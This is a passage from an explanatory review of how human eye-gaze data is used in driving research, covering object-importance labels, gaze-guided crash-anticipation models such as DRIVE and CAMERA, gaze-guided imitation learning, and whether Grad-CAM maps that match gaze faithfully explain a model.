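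Many glances may not be responses to any particular object. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, an on-road case study of one driving instructor, found that he or she kept scanning the whole scene and never looked at anything for long, a habit that Finnish driving schools teach. In Indian city traffic, *Eyes on the Road* (2026) found that the type of object affected how long novices looked at it more than it did for experienced road users. Novices tended to look longer at cars and motorcycles, which the study attributes to their being conspicuous. A novice's long look is therefore probably weaker evidence that the object mattered.

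Conspicuous objects attract the eyes, but decisions do not always depend on them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite an experiment in which people looked at pictures of road scenes and judged whether to stop or go. They could do this both when they saw only the most conspicuous regions and when those regions were masked.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking drivers directly which objects matter. In *On-Road Object Importance Estimation*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had an experienced driver label the important objects in 9,858 frames of road video. A second experienced driver checked the labels, and a third joined the discussion if the first two could not agree. The drivers marked 5,052 of 44,120 objects as important, or 11%, whereas BDD-A viewers looked at about 38% of the objects in an average frame. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different roads,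 but it suggests that people look at many more objects than they would call important.

According to Nan and colleagues, these judgements depend on the driver's intended path and on traffic rules as well as on what is visible. An oncoming car may be unimportant if a lane marking separates it from the driver's lane, and much more important without the marking. A gaze map doesn't record that reasoning. However, the labels are opinions about what should matter to a driver, and they don't show that the driver in the video would have behaved differently without the object.

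### Where the driver is going, and who is driving

Drivers look at different things in the same scene depending on what they are trying to do. When experimenters tell them to prioritise keeping a steady speed over following another vehicle, they check the speedometer more often. Information about the driver's task also helped the model that preceded *SCOUT+* predict gaze. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared a version that received only video with one that also received information on the driver's manoeuvres and right of way. On DR(eye)VE, the extra information improved the KL divergence from 1.07 to 0.92 overall, and from 3.11 to 2.09 at junctions without traffic lights where the driver had to yield.

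A person watching a recording in a laboratory lacks some of this information, because they may not know that the car is about to turn left until it does. They also don't have to drive. In one experiment that Kotseruba and Tsotsos review, people who controlled the vehicle scanned the scene less, looked closer to the car, and took 1 to 1.5 seconds longer to react to hazards than people who only watched. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 to 21 metres in that time. A gaze map pooled from viewers could therefore highlight a pedestrian well before a driver would have responded to them.

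Having viewers turn a wheel and press pedals to match the recorded drive may narrow this gap. Another experiment in the review found that people distributed their attention the same way during this "shadow driving" as when controlling the vehicle.

Even a perfect record of what the driver attended to and used would not show whether the third assumption holds. Li and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops behind another car at a red light. The driver probably looked at the car ahead and used it to judge where to stop, but would have stopped for the light anyway. Identifying the cause requires knowing what the driver would have done without the car, which gaze cannot show.

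### A direct test on the Honda dataset

Li, Chan and Chen tried to answer this question with a model, and compared the result with the objects that a gaze predictor selects. Their model learns to classify short clips of real driving as "Go" or "Stop", where "Stop" also covers yielding and steering around something. It receives three frames spanning about a second. One part of the system detects and tracks the vehicles and pedestrians, and another summarises the whole view. Recurrent networks then combine each summary over time. If hₑ is the summary of the view and h₁ to h_N are the summaries of the N objects, the final classifier receives

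g = hₑ ⊕ (1/N) Σ hᵢ

where ⊕ means joining two lists of numbers end to end.

To remove object k, the system drops hₖ from the sum and treats the pixels inside the object's box as missing in every frame. It masks the pixels with partial convolutions, a type of network layer first used to fill holes in pictures. The model then computes a new "Go" score, and the object whose removal gives the highest score counts as the cause. The procedure selects an object in every "Stop" clip, however little the score changes. It tests only vehicles and pedestrians, so it would give the wrong explanation for a driver who stopped for a traffic cone.

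The model learns only from "Go" and "Stop" labels, which don't identify the object that made the driver stop. During training, Li and colleagues also removed random objects from "Go" clips and kept the label, reasoning that a driver who went ahead with a pedestrian on the pavement would also have gone ahead without one. This raised accuracy in all four situations they tested, with the largest gain for parked vehicles, from 24.7% to 39.8%. They could not do the same with "Stop" clips without already knowing which object caused the stop.

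The test used 630 frames from the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which contains 104 hours of ordinary driving. Annotators had marked the cause of the driver's response in each frame: a crossing vehicle (311 frames), a crossing pedestrian (84), a parked vehicle (136) or congestion (99). An answer counted as correct if its box overlapped the annotated box by at least a set threshold, and Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. The score therefore depends on both whether the system chose the right object and how closely its box matched the annotated one.

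For the gaze comparison, they ran Xia and colleagues' BDD-A predictor on each frame, averaged the predicted gaze inside each detected box, and chose the box with the highest average. Two other methods use attention weights from driving models that Li and colleagues trained on the Honda data. One picks the object with the largest weight. The other, adapted from Kim and Canny, discards objects with very low weights and then masks the remaining ones to measure their effect, so it is largely a removal test too.

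| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| BDD-A gaze predictor | 16.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Largest attention weight | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Attention weights, then masking | 41.9% | 21.5% | 34.6% | 62.7% |
| Object removal | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |

The gaze predictor did barely better than chance at finding the crossing vehicle or pedestrian. For pedestrians, it beat chance by 1.8 percentage points, or about one and a half frames out of 84. It did clearly better than chance only in congestion, where the cause is usually the car straight ahead. Li and colleagues found that the hot spots in the predicted maps tended to cluster around the road's vanishing point, so centre bias probably explains both the near-chance results and the better result in congestion.

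### How much the test shows about gaze

These results are bad for the gaze predictor, but they are weaker evidence about gaze itself. The Honda dataset has no gaze recordings, so the test used predictions of where people would look, from a model trained on a different dataset. Li and colleagues call the gaze and random scores "not directly comparable" with their own and include them to indicate how hard the task is.

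The method of choosing an object also put the gaze predictor at a disadvantage. It averaged the predicted gaze values over each object's box, which penalises large objects. A van crossing close to the camera may have high values only on its front, while a distant car at the vanishing point is small enough for its whole box to have high values. Rong and colleagues' rule, which takes the highest value in the box, has the opposite bias. Trying both rules would have shown how much of the failure was due to the averaging.

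In the follow-up, *DROID*, Li and colleagues explain how the boxes used as labels were chosen. Each scene already had a label for the type of cause, such as a crossing vehicle. Two annotators then marked the closest object of that type, and a third person checked that they agreed. The driver was not asked, so if a driver waited for the second of two pedestrians, the label could easily be on the first. The labels also favor any method that tends to choose nearby objects, and neither paper's comparison includes a rule that simply picks the nearest vehicle, which might do very well in congestion.

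The removal method had help of its own in 2020, when Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the four situations. In *DROID*, they trained one redesigned model for all of them:

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-A gaze predictor | 16.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Largest attention weight, same model as removal | 25.0% | 9.6% | 18.7% | 57.4% |
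| Object removal, one model | 32.5% | 12.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

Removal still came first in every situation, but for pedestrians its lead over predicted gaze shrank from 18 points to 4. Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned too little about pedestrians, because the detector found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian. The new model also has a different design, so the drop may not be due entirely to using one model for all four situations.

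The *DROID* model correctly predicted "Go" or "Stop" for 93% of samples in a separate, larger test. But for crossing vehicles, removal picked out the annotated object in only 37% of frames, even at the most lenient overlap threshold. A model can evidently predict that a driver will stop without relying on the object that annotators marked as the cause. It might respond to the traffic as a whole, or to signs in the video that the car is already slowing down. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Removal explains why the driver stopped only if the model and the driver depend on the same things.

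The mistakes that Li and colleagues show in their 2020 paper fit this reading. In one, the driver wants to turn right and stops for a car, but the model wrongly predicts the driver's direction and picks a white pickup truck as the cause. In another, at a four-way stop, the model fails to predict which car will move first. The model can do well when it gets the driver's intention right. With three pedestrians crossing in different directions and the driver about to turn left, it correctly chose the pedestrian on the left.

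A stronger test would compare the eye movements of the driver who braked with evidence about the cause that doesn't come from gaze. In a simulator, researchers could show similar drivers the same scene with and without a pedestrian and compare how often drivers brake in each version.

### How soon people look at the object that will crash

Gaze seems better at showing whether people notice a developing crash. Fang and colleagues measured this on DADA-2000. For each video, they found the first frame in which the gaze map peaked on the object that would crash, and counted how many frames this came before or after the start of the accident period. That period starts when half of the object has come into view. They could do this for 26 types of accident.

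For most accident types, viewers on average first looked at the object slightly after the accident period began. The longest average delay was 13 frames, a little under half a second, for accidents in which the filming car hit a motorbike. When a motorbike scraped a truck, viewers were looking at the object before the accident period began. Even a half-second delay may have left time to act before the impact.

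Fang and colleagues compared their own gaze predictor with human viewers on 19 types of accident. The predictor was faster for some types and slower for others. It did better than the viewers when the filming car hit a car, truck or pedestrian, or when motorbikes or cyclists crossed the road. Its predicted gaze reached crossing pedestrians before the accident period started. In some difficult scenes, though, its map missed the crash object entirely.

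These numbers have several limitations. The analysis used an automatic detector to find the crash object and left out videos where the detector failed. Those videos often showed dark or cluttered scenes, where people may also be slow to find the object. An average delay also gives little information about viewers who never looked at the object. Seeing similar accidents in a row may also have primed the viewers.

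Centre bias could also make both people and the model look better at picking out the relevant object than they are. In accidents where one road user hits another, Fang and colleagues found that gaze concentrated near the middle of the picture. If the car that is about to crash appears there, a map that always highlights the middle will highlight the car immediately. Crossing accidents are a better test because gaze spreads further to the sides, so the model's early results for pedestrians are more convincing than its results for cars straight ahead.

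Even a perfect score would not measure what Li and colleagues' test measures, because the object that crashes may not be the one that made the driver act.

### What gaze is still good for

The case for gaze is that people look at relevant things much more often than at irrelevant ones. The drivers in Delft were 2.6 times as likely to look at a relevant road user as at an irrelevant one. Laboratory viewers watching crashes usually found the important object within half a second, without being told which one it was. People are also better at noticing changes to vehicles and signs than changes to trees and buildings, which suggests that their attention depends on what matters for driving, not only on what stands out.

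Pooling gaze data from several viewers reduces the effect of stray glances, but not of errors that the viewers share. If none of them can see down the side road, or if they all look at the middle of the screen, adding more viewers will make the map smoother but will not correct the error.

The Delft figures also show why a warm patch on a gaze map is not enough to identify what caused the driver's action. At a junction with one relevant road user and three irrelevant ones, a driver looking at the Delft rates would on average look at 0.73 relevant road users and 0.83 irrelevant ones. Slightly more than half of the road users they looked at would therefore be irrelevant, and in about a quarter of cases they would not look directly at the relevant one.

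Gaze is therefore more useful for suggesting which objects to test than for deciding which one caused the driver's action. An engineer who wants to know why a driver braked could start with the objects that several viewers looked at, then add anything near the edge of the frame that was on course to cross the car's path.

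## What does human gaze add to models that anticipate crashes?

People quickly find the object that is about to crash, so their gaze might help a model learn which parts of the road scene to use. Researchers hope this will improve warnings and also provide a heat map that explains each warning, because the model used the map to produce it.

### Correctness and lead time

An accident anticipation model sounds an alarm when its risk score passes a threshold. In *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation*, Fang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) distinguish anticipation from accident detection, which locates a crash in time and space. An accident often lasts only one or two seconds and fills a small part of the picture, so models have little to learn from.

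The usual measure of correctness is AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall (the share of crashes that trigger an alarm) against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen crash clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Some papers instead report average precision (AP), which averages the share of alarms that are correct over different levels of recall. The other measure, time to accident, is the time between the first alarm and the start of the accident.

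Lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so a long lead time alone doesn't show that a model anticipates crashes well. DRIVE, a model discussed below, was tested on five-second clips in which the accident starts during the last second. A model that sounded the alarm on the first frame of every clip would achieve an average lead time of about 4.5 seconds without using the video.

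*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* reports that in DADA-2000, the crash dataset with viewers' gaze, the first visible sign of an accident comes on average 1.66 seconds before the accident. Some papers nevertheless report lead times above three seconds, because they count alarms raised before there was anything to see. The paper proposes treating those as false alarms, giving missed accidents a lead time of zero, and comparing models only at false alarm rates up to 10%. This approach depends on annotators marking the first sign correctly, and the paper found some marks that were too early or too late.

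### Input, training target or filter

A model can take a gaze map as input alongside the video. It then also needs a gaze map from an eye tracker or a gaze predictor when it runs in the car.

Gaze can also be a second training target. The model learns to predict both where people looked and whether a crash is coming, because learning one task may improve the other. The car needs no eye tracker, since gaze data is used only in training.

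A model can also multiply the image, or the features computed from it, by a gaze map so that regions people ignore count for less.

These uses differ in what they imply for explanation. A gaze map supplied as input may have no effect on the model's warning. A model trained to predict gaze can do so well while basing its warning on something else. Using the map as a filter constrains the warning, because a region that the map sets to zero cannot affect anything computed from the filtered features.

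### How DRIVE works

Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *DRIVE*, use gaze both as a filter and as a training target. For each frame, their system goes through five steps:

1. A network predicts where people would look in the frame. Bao and colleagues call it a saliency network, but they trained it on DADA-2000 fixations and then froze it, so its output is a predicted gaze map.
2. The system blurs the frame everywhere except around a fixation point that it predicted one step earlier. The same network processes the blurred frame and produces another map, which concentrates on the area around that point.
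3. The system blends the two maps as S = (1 − ρ)S₁ + ρS₂, where S₁ comes from the full frame and S₂ from the blurred one. The weight ρ is the latest accident score, up to a cap m. With a cap of 0.5, an accident score of 0.2 gives the fixation-guided map a 20% share, and a score of 0.9 gives it 50%.
4. The blended map multiplies the frame's visual features, which have 64 channels. Taking the maximum and the average of each channel leaves a summary of 128 numbers.
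5. Another network combines this summary with information from earlier frames. It outputs a new accident score and the next fixation point, and both affect the blend for the next frame.

DRIVE uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the numerical reward it receives. The model receives a reward whenever it correctly sounds the alarm or stays silent. In crash clips, this reward is largest at the first frame and falls exponentially, reaching zero when the accident begins. If time is measured in seconds, the reward falls to about a tenth of its initial value halfway to the accident. This encourages early warnings, but it also rewards correct decisions most when the video contains the least evidence.

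A further reward depends on the distance d between the predicted and recorded fixation points, measured as a fraction of the frame size. It equals exp(−d²/0.1), so an error of a tenth of the frame gives a reward of 0.90 and an error of half the frame gives 0.08. DRIVE applies this reward only after the accident has begun, and an additional training penalty on fixation errors also applies only then. This stage of training therefore doesn't compare the model's predicted fixation points with human ones during the period when the model is supposed to be anticipating the crash.

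Bao and colleagues say fixation data is usually available for only a few accident frames, although DADA-2000 has gaze maps for every frame. The dataset's labelled accident period can begin well before the impact, so if they used that label, some rewarded frames still precede the crash. Before the rewarded frames, the fixation point can still affect the accident score through the filter, so training moves it towards whatever helps the score, which may not be where a person would look.

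### The ten-point drop without fixation prediction

On DADA-2000, DRIVE reached an AUC of 72.27%, compared with 60.19% for the best older method in the comparison. Its AUC fell to 61.91% when Bao and colleagues removed fixation prediction. This drop is the main evidence that gaze improves DRIVE's warnings, though it is weaker evidence than it appears.

Other changes also had large effects. AUC fell to 66.21% without the component that compresses the 128-number summary, and to 63.96% with ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. There was no comparison with a random fixation point or one fixed at the centre of the frame, so blurring most of the picture might help wherever the sharp spot is. The version without fixation prediction presumably kept the frozen network from step 1, and so still used human gaze.

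DRIVE also did well on DAD, a crash dataset with no gaze recordings. Bao and colleagues left out fixation prediction and the fixation-guided map for this test, and the model scored 93.82%, 22 percentage points above the best older method. Its lead on DADA-2000 was 12 points. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from something other than predicting fixations.

*Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Traffic Accidents* (Cho, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) kept most of DRIVE's design but tried different learning algorithms. In its experiments, DRIVE's own algorithm with fixation prediction reached an AUC of only 62.7%, almost exactly what Bao and colleagues got without fixation prediction. Cho and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 50, which may partly explain the lower score.

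The best algorithm reached an AUC of 70.8% and the worst 57.6%. The best one predicted fixations about as accurately as DRIVE's algorithm (a mean squared error of 133 against 134), but its AUC was 8 points higher. If the training procedure alone can change AUC this much, a 10-point difference between two reported scores is not strong evidence about what gaze adds.

### Does the map explain the warning?

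Bao and colleagues go further and claim that DRIVE's map is causally related to its warnings, so that it explains them. One of their experiments varied m, the cap on the share of the fixation-guided map:

| Cap on the fixation-guided map | AUC | Correlation with human gaze | KL divergence from human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.331 | 2.654 |
| 0.8 | 0.726 | 0.226 | 2.986 |
| 1.0 | 0.679 | 0.143 | 7.836 |

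Raising the cap from 0.5 to 0.8 made the warnings more accurate but the map less like human gaze. The model in the table that anticipates crashes best doesn't have the most human-like map. A narrow map may improve the accident score because it removes most of the background, but match human gaze less closely because several viewers look at several places. The paper gives 0.5 as the default cap, but its main result of 72.27% is much closer to the AUC for 0.8.

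Bao and colleagues emphasise that, at each cap, letting the accident score set the blend gave both a higher AUC and a closer match to gaze than a fixed blend did. They take this as evidence of a strong correlation between attention and anticipation. That is fair for a given cap, but the correlation reverses when the cap goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

Removing the map from the trained model, by setting it to 1 everywhere, reduced recall and AUC. Inverting the map, so that the regions it had favoured counted least, also reduced both. The accident score therefore depends causally on the map, which most papers with heat maps don't establish.

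But this tests the whole map, so it doesn't show that a highlighted cyclist raised the score. A model trained with a fixed blob in the middle of every frame would probably also do worse if someone removed or inverted the blob, because it would have learned to work with filtered features. An object removal test could check whether the score falls most when the road user that the map highlights is removed.

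In DRIVE, a higher accident score gives the fixation-guided map a larger share of the blend in the next frame, up to the cap. A rising score can therefore make the blended map tighten around a motorbike. The tightening alone does not show that the motorbike caused the alarm, though an engineer might read it that way.

### Later anticipators and a stricter test

*Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a model, CAP, to reconstruct viewers' gaze maps as well as predict accidents. The paper's motivating example is a pedestrian in the dark whom an object detector easily misses but viewers look at. CAP also learns from written descriptions of the scene, so its overall score doesn't show how much gaze contributes.

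*Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAMERA, a model that uses gaze in three ways. It takes gaze maps as input, it is trained to make its own map of risky areas more like them, and it raises its alarm threshold when gaze is spread out. It also lowers the threshold when the scene is complex. On DADA-2000, CAMERA reached an AUC of 89.6%, compared with 82% for CAP and 69% for DRIVE.

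The ablations in that paper don't isolate gaze either. Removing the feature extraction module lowered AP from 80.5% to 65.7%, but that module processes the video and text as well as the gaze maps. Zhang and colleagues also removed the fusion module and the recurrent network, but they didn't test a version that lacked only gaze.

Recorded gaze is also a problematic input because the people whose gaze was recorded were anticipating the crash themselves. Their eyes may have jumped to the motorbike as soon as it swerved, and a model that receives their gaze maps can use that reaction. It would not have that help in a car whose driver had missed the motorbike.

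CAMERA's average lead time is 4.48 seconds. If the test clips are five seconds long, as DRIVE's are, the typical alarm comes almost at the start of the clip. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* retrained several older models and tested them under its stricter rules. The table gives average recall over false alarm rates from 0 to 10%, for alarms between half a second and two seconds before the crash. Random alarms would average 5% recall.

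| Model | Designed to learn from gaze? | Recall on CAP-DATA | Recall on DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Yes | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| DRIVE | Yes | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Simple baseline | No | 28.3% | 21.3% |
| GSC | No | 30.5% | 24.2% |
| The paper's own model | No | 42.9% | 33.2% |

The simple baseline is an image network followed by a recurrent network, and GSC models the relations between road users as a graph. CAP-DATA is larger than DADA-2000 but has gaze for only some of its videos, so the DADA-2000 column is the better test of models that learn from gaze. On DADA-2000, CAP did about as well as random alarms, and DRIVE did only slightly better.

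This doesn't mean that gaze harmed them, because the models differ in many other ways and retrained competitors often do worse than their developers' own versions. DRIVE's reward also encourages very early alarms, which these rules count as false. CAP had a longer average lead time than the simple baseline on DADA-2000 (0.50 seconds versus 0.41), but learning from gaze evidently doesn't guarantee useful warnings.

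*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-video datasets, suggests that the gaze data in DADA-2000 may be inadequate for teaching models where to attend in dangerous situations. In one of its examples, gaze stays on the vehicle responsible for the first crash and misses approaching motorcycles and pedestrians that could be involved in a second. A model that reproduced this gaze exactly would also miss them.

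### Gaze as a remedy for causal confusion

The case for gaze is stronger in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Such a model can rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action, a problem called causal confusion. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that is lit in every recording of the driver braking. If the dashboard is visible in the model's input, the model may learn to brake when the indicator is lit and ignore the traffic light that made the driver brake. It then copies the recordings well but fails on the road, where the indicator lights up only once the car is already braking.

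Drivers look at the traffic light and seldom at the indicator, so gaze could help a model tell the two apart. GABRIL turns gaze into a soft mask for each frame, adding weaker spots for gaze from nearby past and future frames. During training, it penalises differences between this mask and a map of how active the model's last image-processing layer is at each position. The model needs no gaze data after training.

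Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that misleading cues don't affect a policy if the expert's gaze doesn't change when those cues change and the gaze mask contains everything the policy uses to choose its action. They accept that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a mask alone contains too little information to drive with. The proof also covers useless policies, such as one that always outputs the same action.

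Their experiments are more informative. They recorded people playing 15 Atari games and trained models on two versions of the images, one ordinary and one that also displayed the player's previous action. That display is a tempting false cue, because players often repeat an action. The table gives the average change in game score compared with plain imitation:

| Method | Ordinary games | Games with the false cue |
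|---|---|---|
| Gaze map as an extra input | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| Gaze map as a filter on a copy of the image | +3.5% | +8.0% |
| Gaze position as a second output | +5.2% | +12.8% |
| GABRIL | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| Hiding random objects during training, no gaze | +13.0% | +11.3% |

GABRIL's advantage doubled when the false cue was present, as one would expect if gaze reduces causal confusion. The method without gaze did equally well on ordinary games but fell behind on those with the cue. How a model uses gaze also matters, since adding it as an input made the scores worse.

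The false cue was easy to expose with gaze, though, because it had its own place on the screen, away from the action. The researchers' description also suggests that they added it after the recordings, in which case the players could not have looked at it. On the road, drivers can look directly at a misleading cue. For example, a driver who stops for a red light behind another car looks at that car too, so a gaze mask would highlight its brake lights along with the traffic light.

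In CARLA, a driving simulator, Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten tasks that seemed likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 drives for each. GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. It also outperformed the other gaze methods they tested, but they trained only one model per method, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The two gains were similar, though one might expect a larger gain in the new conditions if the benefit came mainly from ignoring misleading cues, since such cues are more likely to fail there.

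GABRIL isn't designed to address the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion over time. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so a model can do well in training by continuing what the car was already doing. A mask that marks where to look doesn't prevent this, because the road ahead that it marks also shows that the car is slowing down.

### Is it the gaze, or just the guidance?

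Training a model to concentrate on part of the image might help even if the target didn't come from people. None of the driving experiments above tested this by replacing gaze with a central blob or an even spread. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, did so for robot arms. They recorded the gaze of people controlling a robot through its cameras, and used it as a training target for the robot's attention weights. On six tasks, with 100 trials each, the average success rates were:

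| Training target for attention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Output of an off-the-shelf gaze predictor | 67.2% |
| No target | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Even spread over the image | 49.5% |

Guiding attention towards the centre or spreading it evenly made performance worse, so the content of the gaze maps mattered. Predicted gaze still provided more than half of the benefit. This is encouraging for driving, where predicted gaze is much easier to obtain than recorded gaze, although the predictor's weakness away from the centre of the road might reduce the benefit.

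The strength of the guidance also mattered. When Pani and colleagues gave gaze ten times as much weight in training, success fell to 58.0%, slightly below the result without gaze. With 10,000 times the weight, it fell to 38.0%. Training that pushed hardest for a match with people therefore didn't produce the best model, which is consistent with the results for DRIVE's cap.

Across all 18 tasks, gaze raised success by 11 points in familiar conditions and by 10 when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. As in CARLA, gaze improved the models overall but gave no extra benefit when the scene changed.

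People can also choose the important objects directly when training a planner. *FocusDrive* learned from objects that an annotator had selected in 13.1% of its training scenes. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark scored out of 100, it reached 88.9 after supervised training, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in text. After reinforcement learning, the lead was 0.9 points. A version that gave the object's location as written coordinates reached 88.3, so some of the gain came from how the model represents the object. The experiments didn't include a version trained on recorded gaze, so they don't show whether gaze or the annotator's choices work better for training.

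Planners can also benefit from guidance that involves no human gaze. In *GGDriver* (2026), "gaze" refers to the planner's closer processing of image patches along a candidate path. Adding this step raised the planner's NAVSIM score for staying on the drivable part of the road by 6.0 points.

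## Does a saliency map explain a model better when it matches human gaze?

Some researchers compute a saliency map from a model that was not trained on gaze, then score the map by how closely it matches where people looked. They take a high score to mean that the map explains the model well. Karim and colleagues did this for crash anticipation in 2021, in the study with 12 volunteers. They describe their model and data in enough detail to check whether the conclusion follows.

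### The anticipator and its Grad-CAM maps

Their model processes dashcam video one frame at a time. An image network turns each frame into 512 feature maps, each a 14-by-14 grid that responds to some visual pattern. Another layer compresses these maps into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a recurrent network combines the list with a summary of the previous three frames. The model outputs one score for "accident" and one for "no accident", and converts them into a probability.

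Grad-CAM explains the accident score in four steps:

1. Call the accident score y, and let Aₖ(u,v) be the strength of feature map k in cell (u,v). Compute the gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v), which measures how fast the score would rise if that feature became slightly stronger in that cell.
2. Average the gradient over all 196 cells to get one weight per feature map: αₖ = (1/196) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v).
3. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative results to zero: M = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ).
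4. Enlarge M to the size of the video frame and lay it over the picture.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over a car, their strengths are 4 and 1, so the cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell over open road, the strengths are 0 and 5, which gives −1, so the map shows nothing there. A Grad-CAM map for "accident" therefore leaves out anything that lowered the risk score, such as a gap the car could escape into.

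The averaging in step 2 also loses information in this network, because the layer after the feature maps has separate weights for each cell instead of treating every part of the picture alike. A feature can therefore raise the score on the left of the picture and lower it on the right. Its average effect may then be close to zero, so it vanishes from the map. The formula also uses only the current frame, although the score depends on earlier frames too. If a car swerved a moment ago and the recurrent network still carries that information, the current map may not show it.

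### Scoring the maps against gaze

The volunteers had between three months and 18 years of driving experience. They watched 100 five-second clips from the test portion of the Car Crash Dataset (CCD) in random order and imagined that they were driving. Half of the clips contained a crash that began at a random moment in the last two seconds. The eye tracker recorded about 144 gaze points per frame. Karim and colleagues blurred these into a gaze map and counted every pixel above a threshold as looked at.

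They then compared several ways of computing a saliency map from the same model. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that emphasises positive gradients, while Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern in the feature maps and no gradients. Another variant, XGrad-CAM, scored almost exactly the same as Grad-CAM. For NSS, 0 is chance level and higher is better, while for KL divergence lower is better. AUC here is roughly the probability that a pixel people looked at scores higher on the map than one they didn't, so 0.50 is chance level.

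| Method | NSS, crash clips | NSS, safe clips | AUC, crash clips | KL divergence, crash clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 4.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 12.75 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 13.13 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM explain the model's decisions best, and that the model focuses on the most salient regions "just like a human does". Grad-CAM++ has a higher AUC, but they discount this because AUC doesn't penalise false hot spots the way NSS does.

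On the safe clips, Grad-CAM++ matches gaze much better than Grad-CAM, so by the same standard it should be the better explanation. Karim and colleagues instead count Grad-CAM's low score in its favour. They argue that when there is no danger, the maps scatter while people still have to look somewhere, so a good method should show a large difference between crash clips and safe ones. That is a sensible claim about the model, but it credits Grad-CAM for matching gaze on the crash clips and for failing to match it on the safe ones, which abandons gaze as the benchmark for half of the clips.

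In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, a companion study on CCD clips, Li, Karim and Qin found that gaze in safe clips clustered tightly around the middle of the frame. The table doesn't include a centre-only map, which might well beat every method in it on those clips.

### Warnings that come too early

Karim and colleagues report that their model anticipates crashes 4.57 seconds ahead on average, which is longer than their clips should allow. Each clip lasts five seconds, and the crash starts at a random point in the last two, or about four seconds in on average. Lead time is supposed to end when the crash starts, so even alarms on the first frame of every clip would average only about 4 seconds. In the paper's example, the crash starts at frame 38 of a clip with ten frames per second, so no alarm could come more than 3.8 seconds ahead, and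 the reported lead time is 3.2 seconds. Karim and colleagues may have measured the average lead time to the end of the clip, but they don't say so.

The companion study gives a more believable number for a related anticipator, but that number is suspicious for a different reason. The study's six volunteers first looked at an object involved in the crash an average of 2.61 seconds beforehand, and the model's warnings came about a second earlier, roughly 3.6 seconds before the crash. The volunteers took 0.81 seconds on average to notice these objects, so the first one appeared about 3.4 seconds before the crash. The model's average warning therefore came at about the time the first object appeared, and possibly before it.

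Part of this comes from how lead time is measured. The average covers every alarm threshold from 0 to 1, and a very low threshold triggers an alarm almost immediately. Fang and colleagues note in their survey that very different models can therefore get similar lead times. But at the single threshold that caught 80% of crashes, Karim and colleagues still report a lead time of 4.50 seconds, with 93% of alarms correct. Their model could apparently tell crash clips from safe ones almost as soon as they began.

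The training procedure makes this more surprising. Karim and colleagues made the penalty for missing a crash shrink exponentially with the time left before it, so a frame four seconds before the crash counts only about 2% as much as the crash frame. Frames in safe clips count in full, and there are twice as many safe clips as crash clips. If the opening frame gave no clue whether the clip contained a crash, the model would minimize its expected penalty by outputting an accident probability of about 1% there.

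One possible clue is where the videos came from. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2020) introduced CCD, whose safe clips come from BDD100K, a large collection of driving video. The crash clips come from YouTube, according to *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025). Differences in cameras, compression or watermarks could let the model separate the two sets without using the traffic at all. Heavier traffic or worse weather in the crash clips would be a more legitimate clue. The published results don't show which of these the model used.

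The gaze scores don't help either, because a model that relied on image quality could detect it in the pixels of a car as easily as anywhere else, and its saliency map might still cover the cars. A better check would be to run the model on uneventful stretches of YouTube footage. If the risk score stayed high, the model would be responding to the source. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) argues that a reliable model should keep its risk score low until the first visible signs of an accident.

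### What a match is evidence of

All of the maps in the table come from one model processing the same frames, so the causes of the alarm are the same in every row. The gaze scores only rank the maps by plausibility. They would also measure faithfulness if the model depended on what people look at, but the map is supposed to show us what the model depends on. If the model responds to a watermark, a faithful map would highlight the watermark and get a low score. Ke and colleagues' predicted gaze maps would probably score very well, even though they contain no information about the anticipator.

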